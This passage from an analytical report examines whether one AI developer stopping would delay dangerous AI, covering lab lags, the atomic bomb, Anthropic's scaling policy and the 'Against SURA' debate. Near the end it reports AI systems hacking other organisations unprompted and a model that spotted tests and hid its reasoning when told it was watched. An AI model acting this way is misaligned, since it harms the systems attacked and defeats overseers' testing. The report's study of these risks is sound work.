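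The prediction that someone else will build it can be self-fulfilling only if other developers' choices depend on what they expect. Carlsmith acknowledges that some developers may not believe in the risk and would rush whatever anyone else did, in which case the prediction would be true whether or not anyone believed it. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a company is one of these developers. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

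## Whether a developer that stops would be replaced, and how soon

A company that says "someone else will build it" is predicting that another developer will build the system and will do so at about the same time. The company can be right that another developer will build it but wrong about the timing. If the other developer finishes three years later, people have three more years to prepare.

### How close the rivals are

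The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a single measure of AI ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, and by June 2026 seventeen models had taken the lead. Half of them kept it for about seven weeks or less, and none kept it for more than 98 days.

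These figures make the companies look closer than they were. Epoch AI adds an entry whenever a model sets a record, even when OpenAI beats its own record or the increase is within the margin of error. In Epoch's later list of record-setting models, the leading company changes only nine times in the same period, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI led for three stretches of six or seven months each. Google led in between, for 16 days and 23 days.

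The time a different company took to match the leader is more useful for premise 2. Twelve of the seventeen models were OpenAI's. Based on the scores and release dates in Epoch's list, the median wait before another company released an equally good model was about three and a half months, twice as long as the seven weeks. The waits ranged from 38 days for GPT-4o to 216 days for o3. The wait for o3 is sensitive to small differences in score, since xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of it after 84 days.

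Release dates also show only roughly when a company could have released a model. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November. Companies can hold back a finished model until a rival releases one, so these models may not all have been finished within the same ten days.

Open-weight models are further behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in its previous estimate. For each day, Epoch found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model, and counted the time since then as the lag. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated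 the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

That test is generous to open models, and the lag rises to six months if the open model's central score has to be higher than the closed model's. The average difference in score was eight points, and the frontier has been advancing by about 14 points a year, which also suggests a lag of six or seven months. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and because companies with closed models do not always release their best ones.

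Later figures vary with what people measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies the open model in that comparison as GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

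| Who is behind whom | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies behind OpenAI's record-setting models | April 2024 to June 2026 | About 3.5 months (median) |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese models behind American ones | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones on cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
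| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind the closed frontier | December 2026 | 93 days |

So premise 2 is roughly right if "about the same time" means within half a year, but wrong if a few months would make an important difference.

### Why the lag is not the delay

If the leader is four months ahead and stops, the delay to the dangerous system could be shorter or longer than four months. The four-month lag reflects how the companies moved while they were all racing, and one of them stopping would change how the others race.

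The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of gap between a follower and the frontier. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, and most published figures are of this kind. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast and depends on its chips, staff and methods. A developer deciding whether to stop has to forecast further ahead and estimate when a rival, without the developer's example to follow, would reach a capability that nobody has yet.

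Suppose the leader would reach a dangerous capability in T months and its closest rival is g months behind. If the leader stops and the rival then works at s times its previous speed, the rival gets there after (T + g)/s months, so:

delay = (T + g)/s − T

If the rival's speed doesn't change, s is 1 and the delay equals the gap. The table shows the delay for a four-month gap when the speed does change.

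| The rival's speed after the leader stops | Delay if the danger was 12 months away | Delay if the danger was 36 months away |
|---|---|---|
| 20% slower | 8 months | 14 months |
| Unchanged | 4 months | 4 months |
| 20% faster | 1.3 months | None: the danger comes 2.7 months sooner |

The further away the danger is, the less the leader's current lead matters compared with a change in the rival's speed. If the danger is three years away, the rival can make up the leader's entire four-month lead by becoming only 11% faster.

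### What would slow the others down

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes several ways followers save effort by copying the leader. They hire its researchers, hear gossip and reconstruct its methods from public information. The leader's success also shows them that something can be done, which makes it less risky to spend money on trying. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several companies built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

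Followers can also train on answers from the leader's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs severalfold. It doubts that this fully makes up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power, and points out that even a company that copied a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

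The industry analysts SemiAnalysis see a repeating cycle in which one company makes an advance and jumps ahead, then the others work out how it did so and catch up. If that is right, a leader that stops before the next advance could delay its followers by much more than its current lead, because they would have to make the advance themselves.

The evidence that Chinese developers depend on distilling American models is weaker than it looks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a simpler explanation for the strong results of the Chinese company Z.ai's model, that Z.ai is very good at its work and has been building this line of models for longer than almost anyone. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow from three to six months to nine months, now that American companies are protecting their models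 better against distillation. A longer lag would be a sign of real dependence, but this is a forecast in the press. The United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell which change caused the lag to grow.

How much a developer depends on its rivals also varies with its distance from the frontier. Google and Anthropic have both made record-setting models, so if OpenAI stopped, they would probably slow down less than a company that trains on OpenAI's outputs. That company could switch to copying Google or Anthropic, so followers would have no one to copy only if all the leaders stopped.

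### What would speed them up

When a leading company stops, its staff, customers, investors and chip orders can go to its rivals. A rival that hires fifty of its researchers gets people who know which experiments failed, which can save months. Customers who switch to the rival help pay for its next training run. How much rivals gain depends on how the company stops. They can take all of these resources from a company that closes, but only the customers from one that keeps its staff and chips and uses them for safety research.

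Nobody seems to have measured either effect for a leading AI company, and the pauses that some companies began in 2026 were too short to settle the question. So a developer can't even know whether stopping would speed up or slow down its closest rival.

AI that helps with AI research adds to the uncertainty. Suppose research doubles in speed once a company's models reach a certain level. The leader gets there first, so the gap in capability grows. But if the follower gets the same boost four months later, it stays four months behind. The time gap widens if the leader also has more chips to run its AI researchers on, which Epoch AI thinks could happen over the next few years. It narrows if the leader sells access to those researchers and the follower uses them. If the leader stops before the speed-up and doesn't resume, another developer benefits from it first.

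### Leaders, followers and sole suppliers

Nobody knows the order in which developers will finish, and a company in second or third place may make the next advance, so its stopping has some chance of delaying the danger. Anthropic, for example, never led Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026, then took the lead with Claude Fable 5. If the order were certain, a follower that stopped would cause no direct delay. The expected delay calculated earlier for five equal developers also allows for this uncertainty.

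A company can slow AI development much more by stopping if everyone else depends on it. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. If it stopped selling them, chipmakers could keep using the machines they have but could not expand as planned, and a competitor would probably need years to catch up. This would slow every AI developer that needs more chips, whereas a single developer that stopped would directly slow only its own work.

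Even a sole supplier has to consider substitutes. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Restricting supply can delay the affected companies and also give them a reason to build a replacement.

### Inventions made twice and inventions nobody pursued

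People who think replacement is inevitable can point to many cases of simultaneous invention. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both devised calculus, Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventions appear once a culture has accumulated the necessary parts, so no particular inventor is indispensable.

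In the 1960s, the sociologist Robert Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries in detail, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Merton suggested that many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have had more if other people working on the same problem had not read about the discovery and given up. In this report's terms, those people were backup causes preempted by the first publication.

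But Merton's data gives less support to premise 2. The independent discoveries were made within a year of each other in only about a fifth of his cases, and they were ten or more years apart in about a third. Ten years would be a very long delay for a dangerous AI system.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance alone could produce such a record. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for an apple on a tree with 1,000 apples. On average, 184 apples would have two men reaching for them, 61 would have three and 15 would have four, which is close to Merton's counts. Yet each man has a 37% chance of being the only one to reach for his apple. Without him, that apple would have stayed on the tree, at least until somebody tried again. So a long list of simultaneous inventions is compatible with individual inventors often making a difference.

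Katja Grace, however, has collected examples of technologies that had obvious value but that people did not pursue, or pursued much more slowly than they could have. They include human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, geoengineering and much of nuclear power. American regulators prohibited human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. A Chinese court imprisoned a scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of babies.

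These cases are good evidence that what is possible and valuable doesn't always get built. They are weaker evidence that one developer can prevent something by stopping, because in most of them a law or a widely shared norm held everyone back. In some cases, the restraint only delayed the work. Biologists agreed in 1974 to suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments, met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss safety rules, and then resumed most of the work.

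Ogburn and Thomas looked for things invented more than once and Grace looked for things people had left alone, so neither collection gives the odds for a new technology. Leading AI systems have features of both groups. Several companies have the knowledge and the incentive to build them, which makes it more likely that a developer that stopped would be replaced. But the work requires huge sites and scarce chips, which would make a ban easier to enforce than a ban on work that needs neither, such as writing a mathematical proof.

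### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a weapon that people built because they thought someone else would. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and scientists around the world soon knew about it. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter that Leo Szilard had helped write. It warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Many scientists who later joined the American project were refugees from Hitler, terrified that he would get the bomb first.

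Germany did have a nuclear programme, which the army took charge of at the start of the war. In early 1942 the army decided that the work would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war's outcome, and it gave up control of most of it. That June, Werner Heisenberg discussed the subject with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who concluded that a bomb was years away. The Germans kept working on a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in Chicago in December 1942. The American project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and Germany had no project close to that size.

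The prediction that Germany would build the bomb was wrong, but it was reasonable in 1939. American and British leaders had little reliable information about the German work, and being second would have been terrible. They could defend starting the project even if they thought a German bomb was unlikely. That defence was harder to make after November 1944, when an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

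Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, he asked to leave, and was gone by the end of the year. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. The others had also joined because of the German threat, but most of them kept working after it disappeared. Rotblat later wrote that some stayed out of scientific curiosity, and that others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan or feared for their careers. His departure did not noticeably delay the first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

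The German programme is also a small example of what happens when a follower can't copy. In 1940, Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. Without Fermi's results to compare against, the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and got a discouraging result. The Germans relied on heavy water instead, most of which came from a single plant in Norway that saboteurs and Allied bombers attacked in 1943. Historians disagree about how much difference the graphite result made, since cost and low priority also held the Germans back.

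Secrecy could also give information away. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a project.

The Soviet Union then did much of what a trailing AI company might do. Its spies sent detailed reports on the American work, and after Hiroshima Stalin turned a small project into a crash programme. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from Los Alamos. The historian David Holloway judged that without this intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, so the espionage saved it perhaps two or three years.

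Holloway's estimate assumes that the Soviet Union had no stolen designs but still knew that the bomb worked. If the United States had never built one, Stalin would have lacked that proof and much of his reason to hurry. That might have added several more years, though nobody can say how many. Britain had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and might have built one first. Premise 1 was therefore probably true of the bomb in the long run, but Premise 2 was false, since no other country was close to having one in 1945.

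Governments have both overestimated and underestimated how close a rival was to building an atomic bomb. The Allies overestimated Germany's progress, while in July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one eight weeks after that estimate. Rival AI companies can learn more about one another than those governments could, because they release products that anyone can test, but they still largely have to guess what the others are building in private.

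### What people could do with a delay

A delay prevents a catastrophe only if somebody completes a necessary piece of work during the extra time. Suppose the dangerous system would arrive in ten months and a safeguard that would stop it needs twelve. A four-month delay then prevents the catastrophe. The delay would make no difference if the safeguard needed nine months, because it would have been ready anyway, or thirty, because it would still be too late. If nobody knows how long the safeguard will take, the chance that the delay prevents the catastrophe is the chance that the safeguard is finished during those four months. If it is equally likely to be finished at any time in the next ten years, that chance is one in thirty.

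How much people can do with the extra time therefore depends on how much they have already done. In four months, a company could test a model more thoroughly and fix some of the flaws it found. Cyber defenders could use the best closed models to prepare, as AISI suggests, but finding flaws is only part of that work. According to one of the reports listed by Epoch AI, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Extra months help against such attacks only if software makers use the time to find ways to deliver fixes faster.

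Larger tasks need more time. Scientists took about eleven months to get from the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus to the first authorised vaccines, with enormous budgets and methods they had studied for years. The European Union took more than three years to get from the first proposal for its AI Act to a law in force. A four-month delay would not be enough to start and finish either task, but it could determine whether one that is nearly done is finished in time.

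A delay can bring nothing but extra months of life if people only wait during it. It also achieves little if the missing safety research requires experiments on the system the developer declined to build, or if the developer keeps collecting chips and makes up the lost time as soon as it resumes.

The timing of a stop matters too, because a leader can use up its lead only once. Suppose a company is four months ahead, and the first dangerous system is two years away. If the company stops for four months now, it can study today's models, but its closest rival may catch up. When the dangerous system is nearly ready, the company may then have no time to test it before someone else releases one. If it waits until then to stop, it could use the four months to study the dangerous system itself, provided it is still ahead and still willing to stop.

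## Whether the replacement would be more dangerous

If another developer would replace the one that stopped and finish only a few months later, whether stopping did any good would depend largely on whose system was safer. Premise 3 of the argument "if we don't build it, someone else will" is that the replacement would be at least as dangerous. Companies that consider themselves careful usually believe it would be more dangerous, and Anthropic gave this as a reason for rewriting its main safety policy in February 2026.

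### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk below an acceptable level. Version 2.2 (2025) kept that commitment. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. If it could not adequately protect a finished model even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights.

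A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer had reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic could do this because its models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them.

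Anthropic moved similar reasoning from the footnote to the introduction in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this scenario has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

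The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic makes commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines roughly as models that could double the speed of AI progress.

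| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed the competitors' safety, and delay if necessary |
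| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commits Anthropic to a delay when it is in a close race with a careless rival. That is when premise 3 is most likely to be true, and also when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. In April 2026, Anthropic revised the policy to say that it may also consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, from July, says the company would "strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

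Anthropic added a check on its own use of the argument. If it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its rivals pose the risk anyway, it must publish a report comparing its models and safeguards with theirs and describing what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic may redact parts of the published version.

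Critics thought the change was much larger than Anthropic suggested. Sophie Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far and describe the old version as a commitment to pause. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and said that Anthropic could have included the condition from the start. The footnote shows that Anthropic had included one by 2025 at the latest, but it was an exception for when a rival had already become a serious danger. Version 3.0 drops the general promise before any rival has.

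### One careful developer and one careless one

Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are each building an AI system. The careful developer's system has a 0.1 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless developer's has a 0.3 chance. The careful developer is deciding whether to leave.

If only the first system to arrive matters, and each developer is equally likely to be first, the risk is 0.20 while the careful developer stays. If it leaves, the careless developer is certain to be first and the risk rises to 0.30.

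But if one harmful system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the careful developer instead lowers the risk by leaving. Suppose its system has a 0.1 chance of being harmful and the other developer's has a 0.3 chance, and these risks are independent. If the careful developer stays, the chance that both systems are harmless is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, so the risk is 0.37, compared with 0.30 if it leaves.

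Leaving might also delay the first system, since one developer usually takes longer to finish than the faster of two. Suppose safety work during the delay cuts the careless system's risk by a third, to 0.20.

| What matters | Careful developer stays | It leaves, with no safety gain | It leaves, and the delay cuts the rival's risk by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first system | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
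| Every system | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With the delay, leaving ties with staying if only the first system matters, and is much better if every system does.

How much safety work the delay would need to produce depends on how likely the careful developer was to finish first. Let q be that chance, c the careful system's risk and r the careless system's risk. If only the first system matters, staying gives a risk of qc + (1 − q)r. Leaving gives the same risk when the delay cuts r by this fraction:

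break-even cut = q × (1 − c/r)

When q, the careful developer's chance of being first, is 50%, the cut has to be 33%. The cut rises to 53% when q is 80%, and to 67% when q is 100%. A careful leader therefore has a stronger case for staying than a careful follower. If a careful developer has no chance of being first, staying makes no difference, so any safety gain from leaving would be a reason to leave.

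The careful developer's risk might also rise above 0.1. If competition leads it to skip tests until its system is as risky as the rival's, staying no longer helps in either row. Anthropic's first conditional commitment has this weakness, because it ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### What a safe first system would have to do

An unsafe first system causes the catastrophe, but if the first system is safe, the careless developer can still finish its own unless something stops it. Anyone who counts only the first system is therefore assuming that a safe one will protect the world from every unsafe one that follows.

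That protection might work only some of the time. The table below shows results for different chances that a safe first system prevents the second from causing a catastrophe. Each developer is again equally likely to be first.

| Chance that a safe first system protects against the second | Risk if the careful developer stays | Risk if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
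| 50% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Staying reduces the risk only if the chance of protection is above about 41%. If the careful developer were certain to be first, 26% would be enough. These figures assume that leaving does not improve safety. If leaving cuts the rival's risk by a third and each developer is equally likely to be first, staying is at best as safe as leaving.

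The first developer, or its government, could provide this protection by using the system to stop everyone else from building one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses this idea under Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The paper focuses on states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every intellectual task, and questions whether the first state to build it could dominate the rest. A developer that could shut down its rivals' data centres would also have to be willing to do so.

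The first system could also help people find defences, such as software repairs or a better alignment method. Repairs could protect people whatever the careless developer did, but an alignment method would protect them only if that developer used it. A careless developer may be the least likely to accept the extra cost.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objection is that winning would not end the danger even if it did bring a decisive advantage. They list five risks that could each kill 100 million people or do comparable harm:

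- A misaligned AGI takes control from humanity.
- Whoever controls an aligned AGI uses it to dominate the world.
- A country goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.
- A series of disruptions weakens society until it collapses.
- People hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until humans have lost control, even though each system does what its users want.

These risks rest on different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one has little reason to reject the others. They could also arise at different stages, including long after someone has built the first AGI. The second and third are a particular problem for anyone relying on a safe first system, because a malicious owner could abuse the same power that would let the owner stop everyone else, and that power might provoke a rival to attack.

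Suppose that each of the five has an independent 5% chance of happening, for a total risk of about 22.6%. A careful winner whose perfectly aligned system completely prevented the first would lower the total to 18.5%. But if the race to build that system raised each of the other four to 7%, the total would be 25.2%, higher than if nobody had raced. These percentages are made up to illustrate how a developer can be right about having the safer system and still increase the overall risk by hurrying to build it first.

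This is a strong argument against racing and a weaker one for leaving the field. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to get AGI sooner than others. A company that keeps up with its rivals but accepts delays for safety might not be racing in that sense. They also give a reason for careful developers to stay, which is that alignment researchers may need the most capable systems, both to study and to help with the research. If so, a company that left would lose some of its ability to make anyone's system safer. But the careful developer's research would have to make its rival's system safer. If every system matters, the careful developer's own risk of 0.1 is worth accepting only if its presence cuts the careless system's risk from 0.3 to below about 0.22.

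### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In a late 2026 post called "Against SURA", the blogger Scott Alexander defended careful companies that stay in the AI race. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In Alexander's definition, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his reply, supporters of SURA think that stopping alone is the only ethical course, with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". They think a company that takes the danger seriously should stop even if it expects others to continue, its employees should quit even if they work on safety, and a country such as the United States should restrict AI even if it expects China to race on.

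Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He groups the alternatives under Plan C. In its best form, careful companies build as long a lead as they can, then use that time to make one system safe. They release it only when companies that worry less about alignment are about to overtake them. If the careful companies stop now, they will have no lead to use. In the example above, a lead makes the careful developer more likely to be first and gives it time to reduce its own risk.

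In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Alexander puts the chance that "a really good Plan C+" would work at 90% or more. He starts from his overall estimate of a 25% chance of doom and reduces it by a little more than half, because a well-run Plan C would be a much better situation than he expects in practice.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Even that may overestimate the lead, since rivals have typically matched OpenAI's record-setting models in about three and a half months. Plan C relies on the lead that careful companies have over careless ones, and the length of that lead depends on which companies count as careful.

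In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) agrees with Alexander and explains how a lead could make AI development safer. He thinks AI could kill everyone if a rogue system evaded the AI agents monitoring it for long enough to use biological weapons, for example. Companies can reduce this risk by paying for more monitoring during training or by delaying when something looks dangerous, but he argues that to do either they need some market power and a lead over the trailing companies. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the others would catch up and companies would take bigger risks. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored his post, though Decker says his views are independent.

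Dario Amodei gives an example of a company using its lead in this way. In a reply that thezvi reprints, he says Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. In the meantime, it gave them to selected partners so they could work on defence. He thinks the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. This is Amodei's own account, and it concerns a delayed release, not a pause in training. But it shows that a company can use a lead to give defenders time, which Anthropic could not have done if several rivals had already been selling equally capable models.

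Decker also believes there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. If so, a pause today would use up a careful company's lead before systems are dangerous enough to need a pause. But a lead of a few months may disappear within three years even if no one pauses, so having one today is weak evidence that a careful company will be ahead when systems become that dangerous.

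Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that Plan C would suffer if every careful company stopped, and that people should prepare for the possibility that no global pause happens. But he thinks it is unclear whether a few more resignations or one more company stopping would make Plan C less likely to work, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help it. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander ignores the better option of a conditional pause, which ends if the others do not follow.

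Mowshowitz is also less confident that care would make enough of a difference. He lists several ways the risk could be above 90% even under Plan C. The method of patching together safety measures until AI can take over the research might not work. The companies might carry it out badly, which he thinks is very likely at their current standard. Or they might solve alignment but have no good plan for what to do with the resulting systems. Suppose the careful system's risk is 0.90 and the careless one's is 0.95. Even if only the first system matters and the careful developer is certain to be first, staying lowers the risk by just 0.05. A delay that cut the careless system's risk from 0.95 to 0.90 would do as much good.

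The disagreement between Alexander and Mowshowitz is therefore partly about how much safer a careful company could make its system. A careful company's decision to stop would seem much worse to someone who expects the company to reduce the risk from 0.3 to 0.1 than to someone who expects a reduction from 0.95 to 0.90.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questions who gets to count as careful. He says he has only medium confidence in his argument. He argues that Plan C amounts in practice to the same thing as the openly nationalistic plans for winning the AI race. In both, people reason that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they should build it before the bad guys do. He grants that Plan C makes perfect sense from the inside, but objects to it using a principle that Alexander once defended, that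 people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that.

The plan has a practical problem whether or not one accepts that principle. Suppose each of two developers thinks its own risk is 0.1 and the other's is 0.3, but both are actually at 0.2. Each concludes that leaving would raise the risk, so both stay. If only the first system matters, the risk is 0.20 whether one or both stay, so their mistake makes no difference. If every system matters, the risk is 0.20 with one developer and 0.36 with both, so their mistake nearly doubles it.

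### Evidence that one developer is safer than another

A developer that relies on premise 3 needs evidence beyond its own opinion that its system is safer. One kind of evidence is what a company gives up for safety. Besides the delay to Mythos, Amodei cites Anthropic's filters against biological misuse, which block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise more permissive models. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had asked what sort of company Anthropic was. Calvin had cited deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. Amodei said the policy change was necessary for flexibility and called the spending ordinary business.

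These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic will accept some losses to prevent misuse. They are weaker evidence that its systems are less likely to escape human control, because a company can have excellent biological filters and still train a system with dangerous aims. Other companies have also made sacrifices. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Luisa Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking.

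Accidents may be better evidence than promises. In 2026, AI systems from several laboratories attacked other organisations' computers without being told to. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* contrasts an Anthropic model that broke into another company's systems because it mistook them for a simulation with an OpenAI model that knew its attack was real. The article treats the second case as more alarming, probably rightly. A model that attacks only what it believes to be a simulation may behave well elsewhere, but it is still dangerous if it often mistakes the real world for a simulation.

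This is weak evidence for ranking the companies. Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, but later retracted this, according to Calvin. Even the UK's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a model, so an accident does not prove that an organisation is unusually careless. A company that runs more agents will also tend to have more accidents, and a company that monitors its agents closely will discover more of its accidents.

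Comparing companies' accident records is even harder when the numbers are small. Suppose two companies each have ten occasions on which a serious accident could happen, and the chance each time is 10% for the careful company and 30% for the careless one. The careful company would have at least as many accidents as the careless one about 19% of the time.

Safety tests avoid some of these problems, but only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Rodriguez reports that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. When testers told it that somebody was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. That decision is evidence against OpenAI being cautious, but the test findings also make it harder for any company to show that its own model is safer, since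 a rival's model might have passed the same tests by recognising them.

Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems safe, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. His estimate was not limited to Anthropic's models, so it can't show whether they are safer than other developers' models.

Anthropic's policy treats its position in the race as part of the case for its safety work. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, has said that "You can't do safety from second place" (quoted in Shapira, 2026, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*). Her claim is too strong as a general rule. A company in second place can still study its own models and develop defences that others use, although it would have less influence over the first dangerous system. It would also have a reason to exaggerate how careless the leader was, because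 that would justify trying to overtake it.

Independent evaluators working inside the companies could provide better evidence, because they could see training records and internal incidents that outsiders cannot. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced that it will allow them in some form. To compare the two companies, the evaluators would need similar access to both and would have to use the same tests. The comparison would also have to include the likely replacement to show whether that developer was more dangerous than the one considering stopping.

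## When one developer's restraint changes what the others do

Premise 4 of the argument "if we don't build it, someone else will" is that our stopping won't make the other developers slower or more careful. The removal effect depends on the same assumption, so if a rival stops because we did, the risk falls by more than the removal effect. Developers mostly have to guess how their rivals would respond, but game theory helps show what that depends on.

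### Two games

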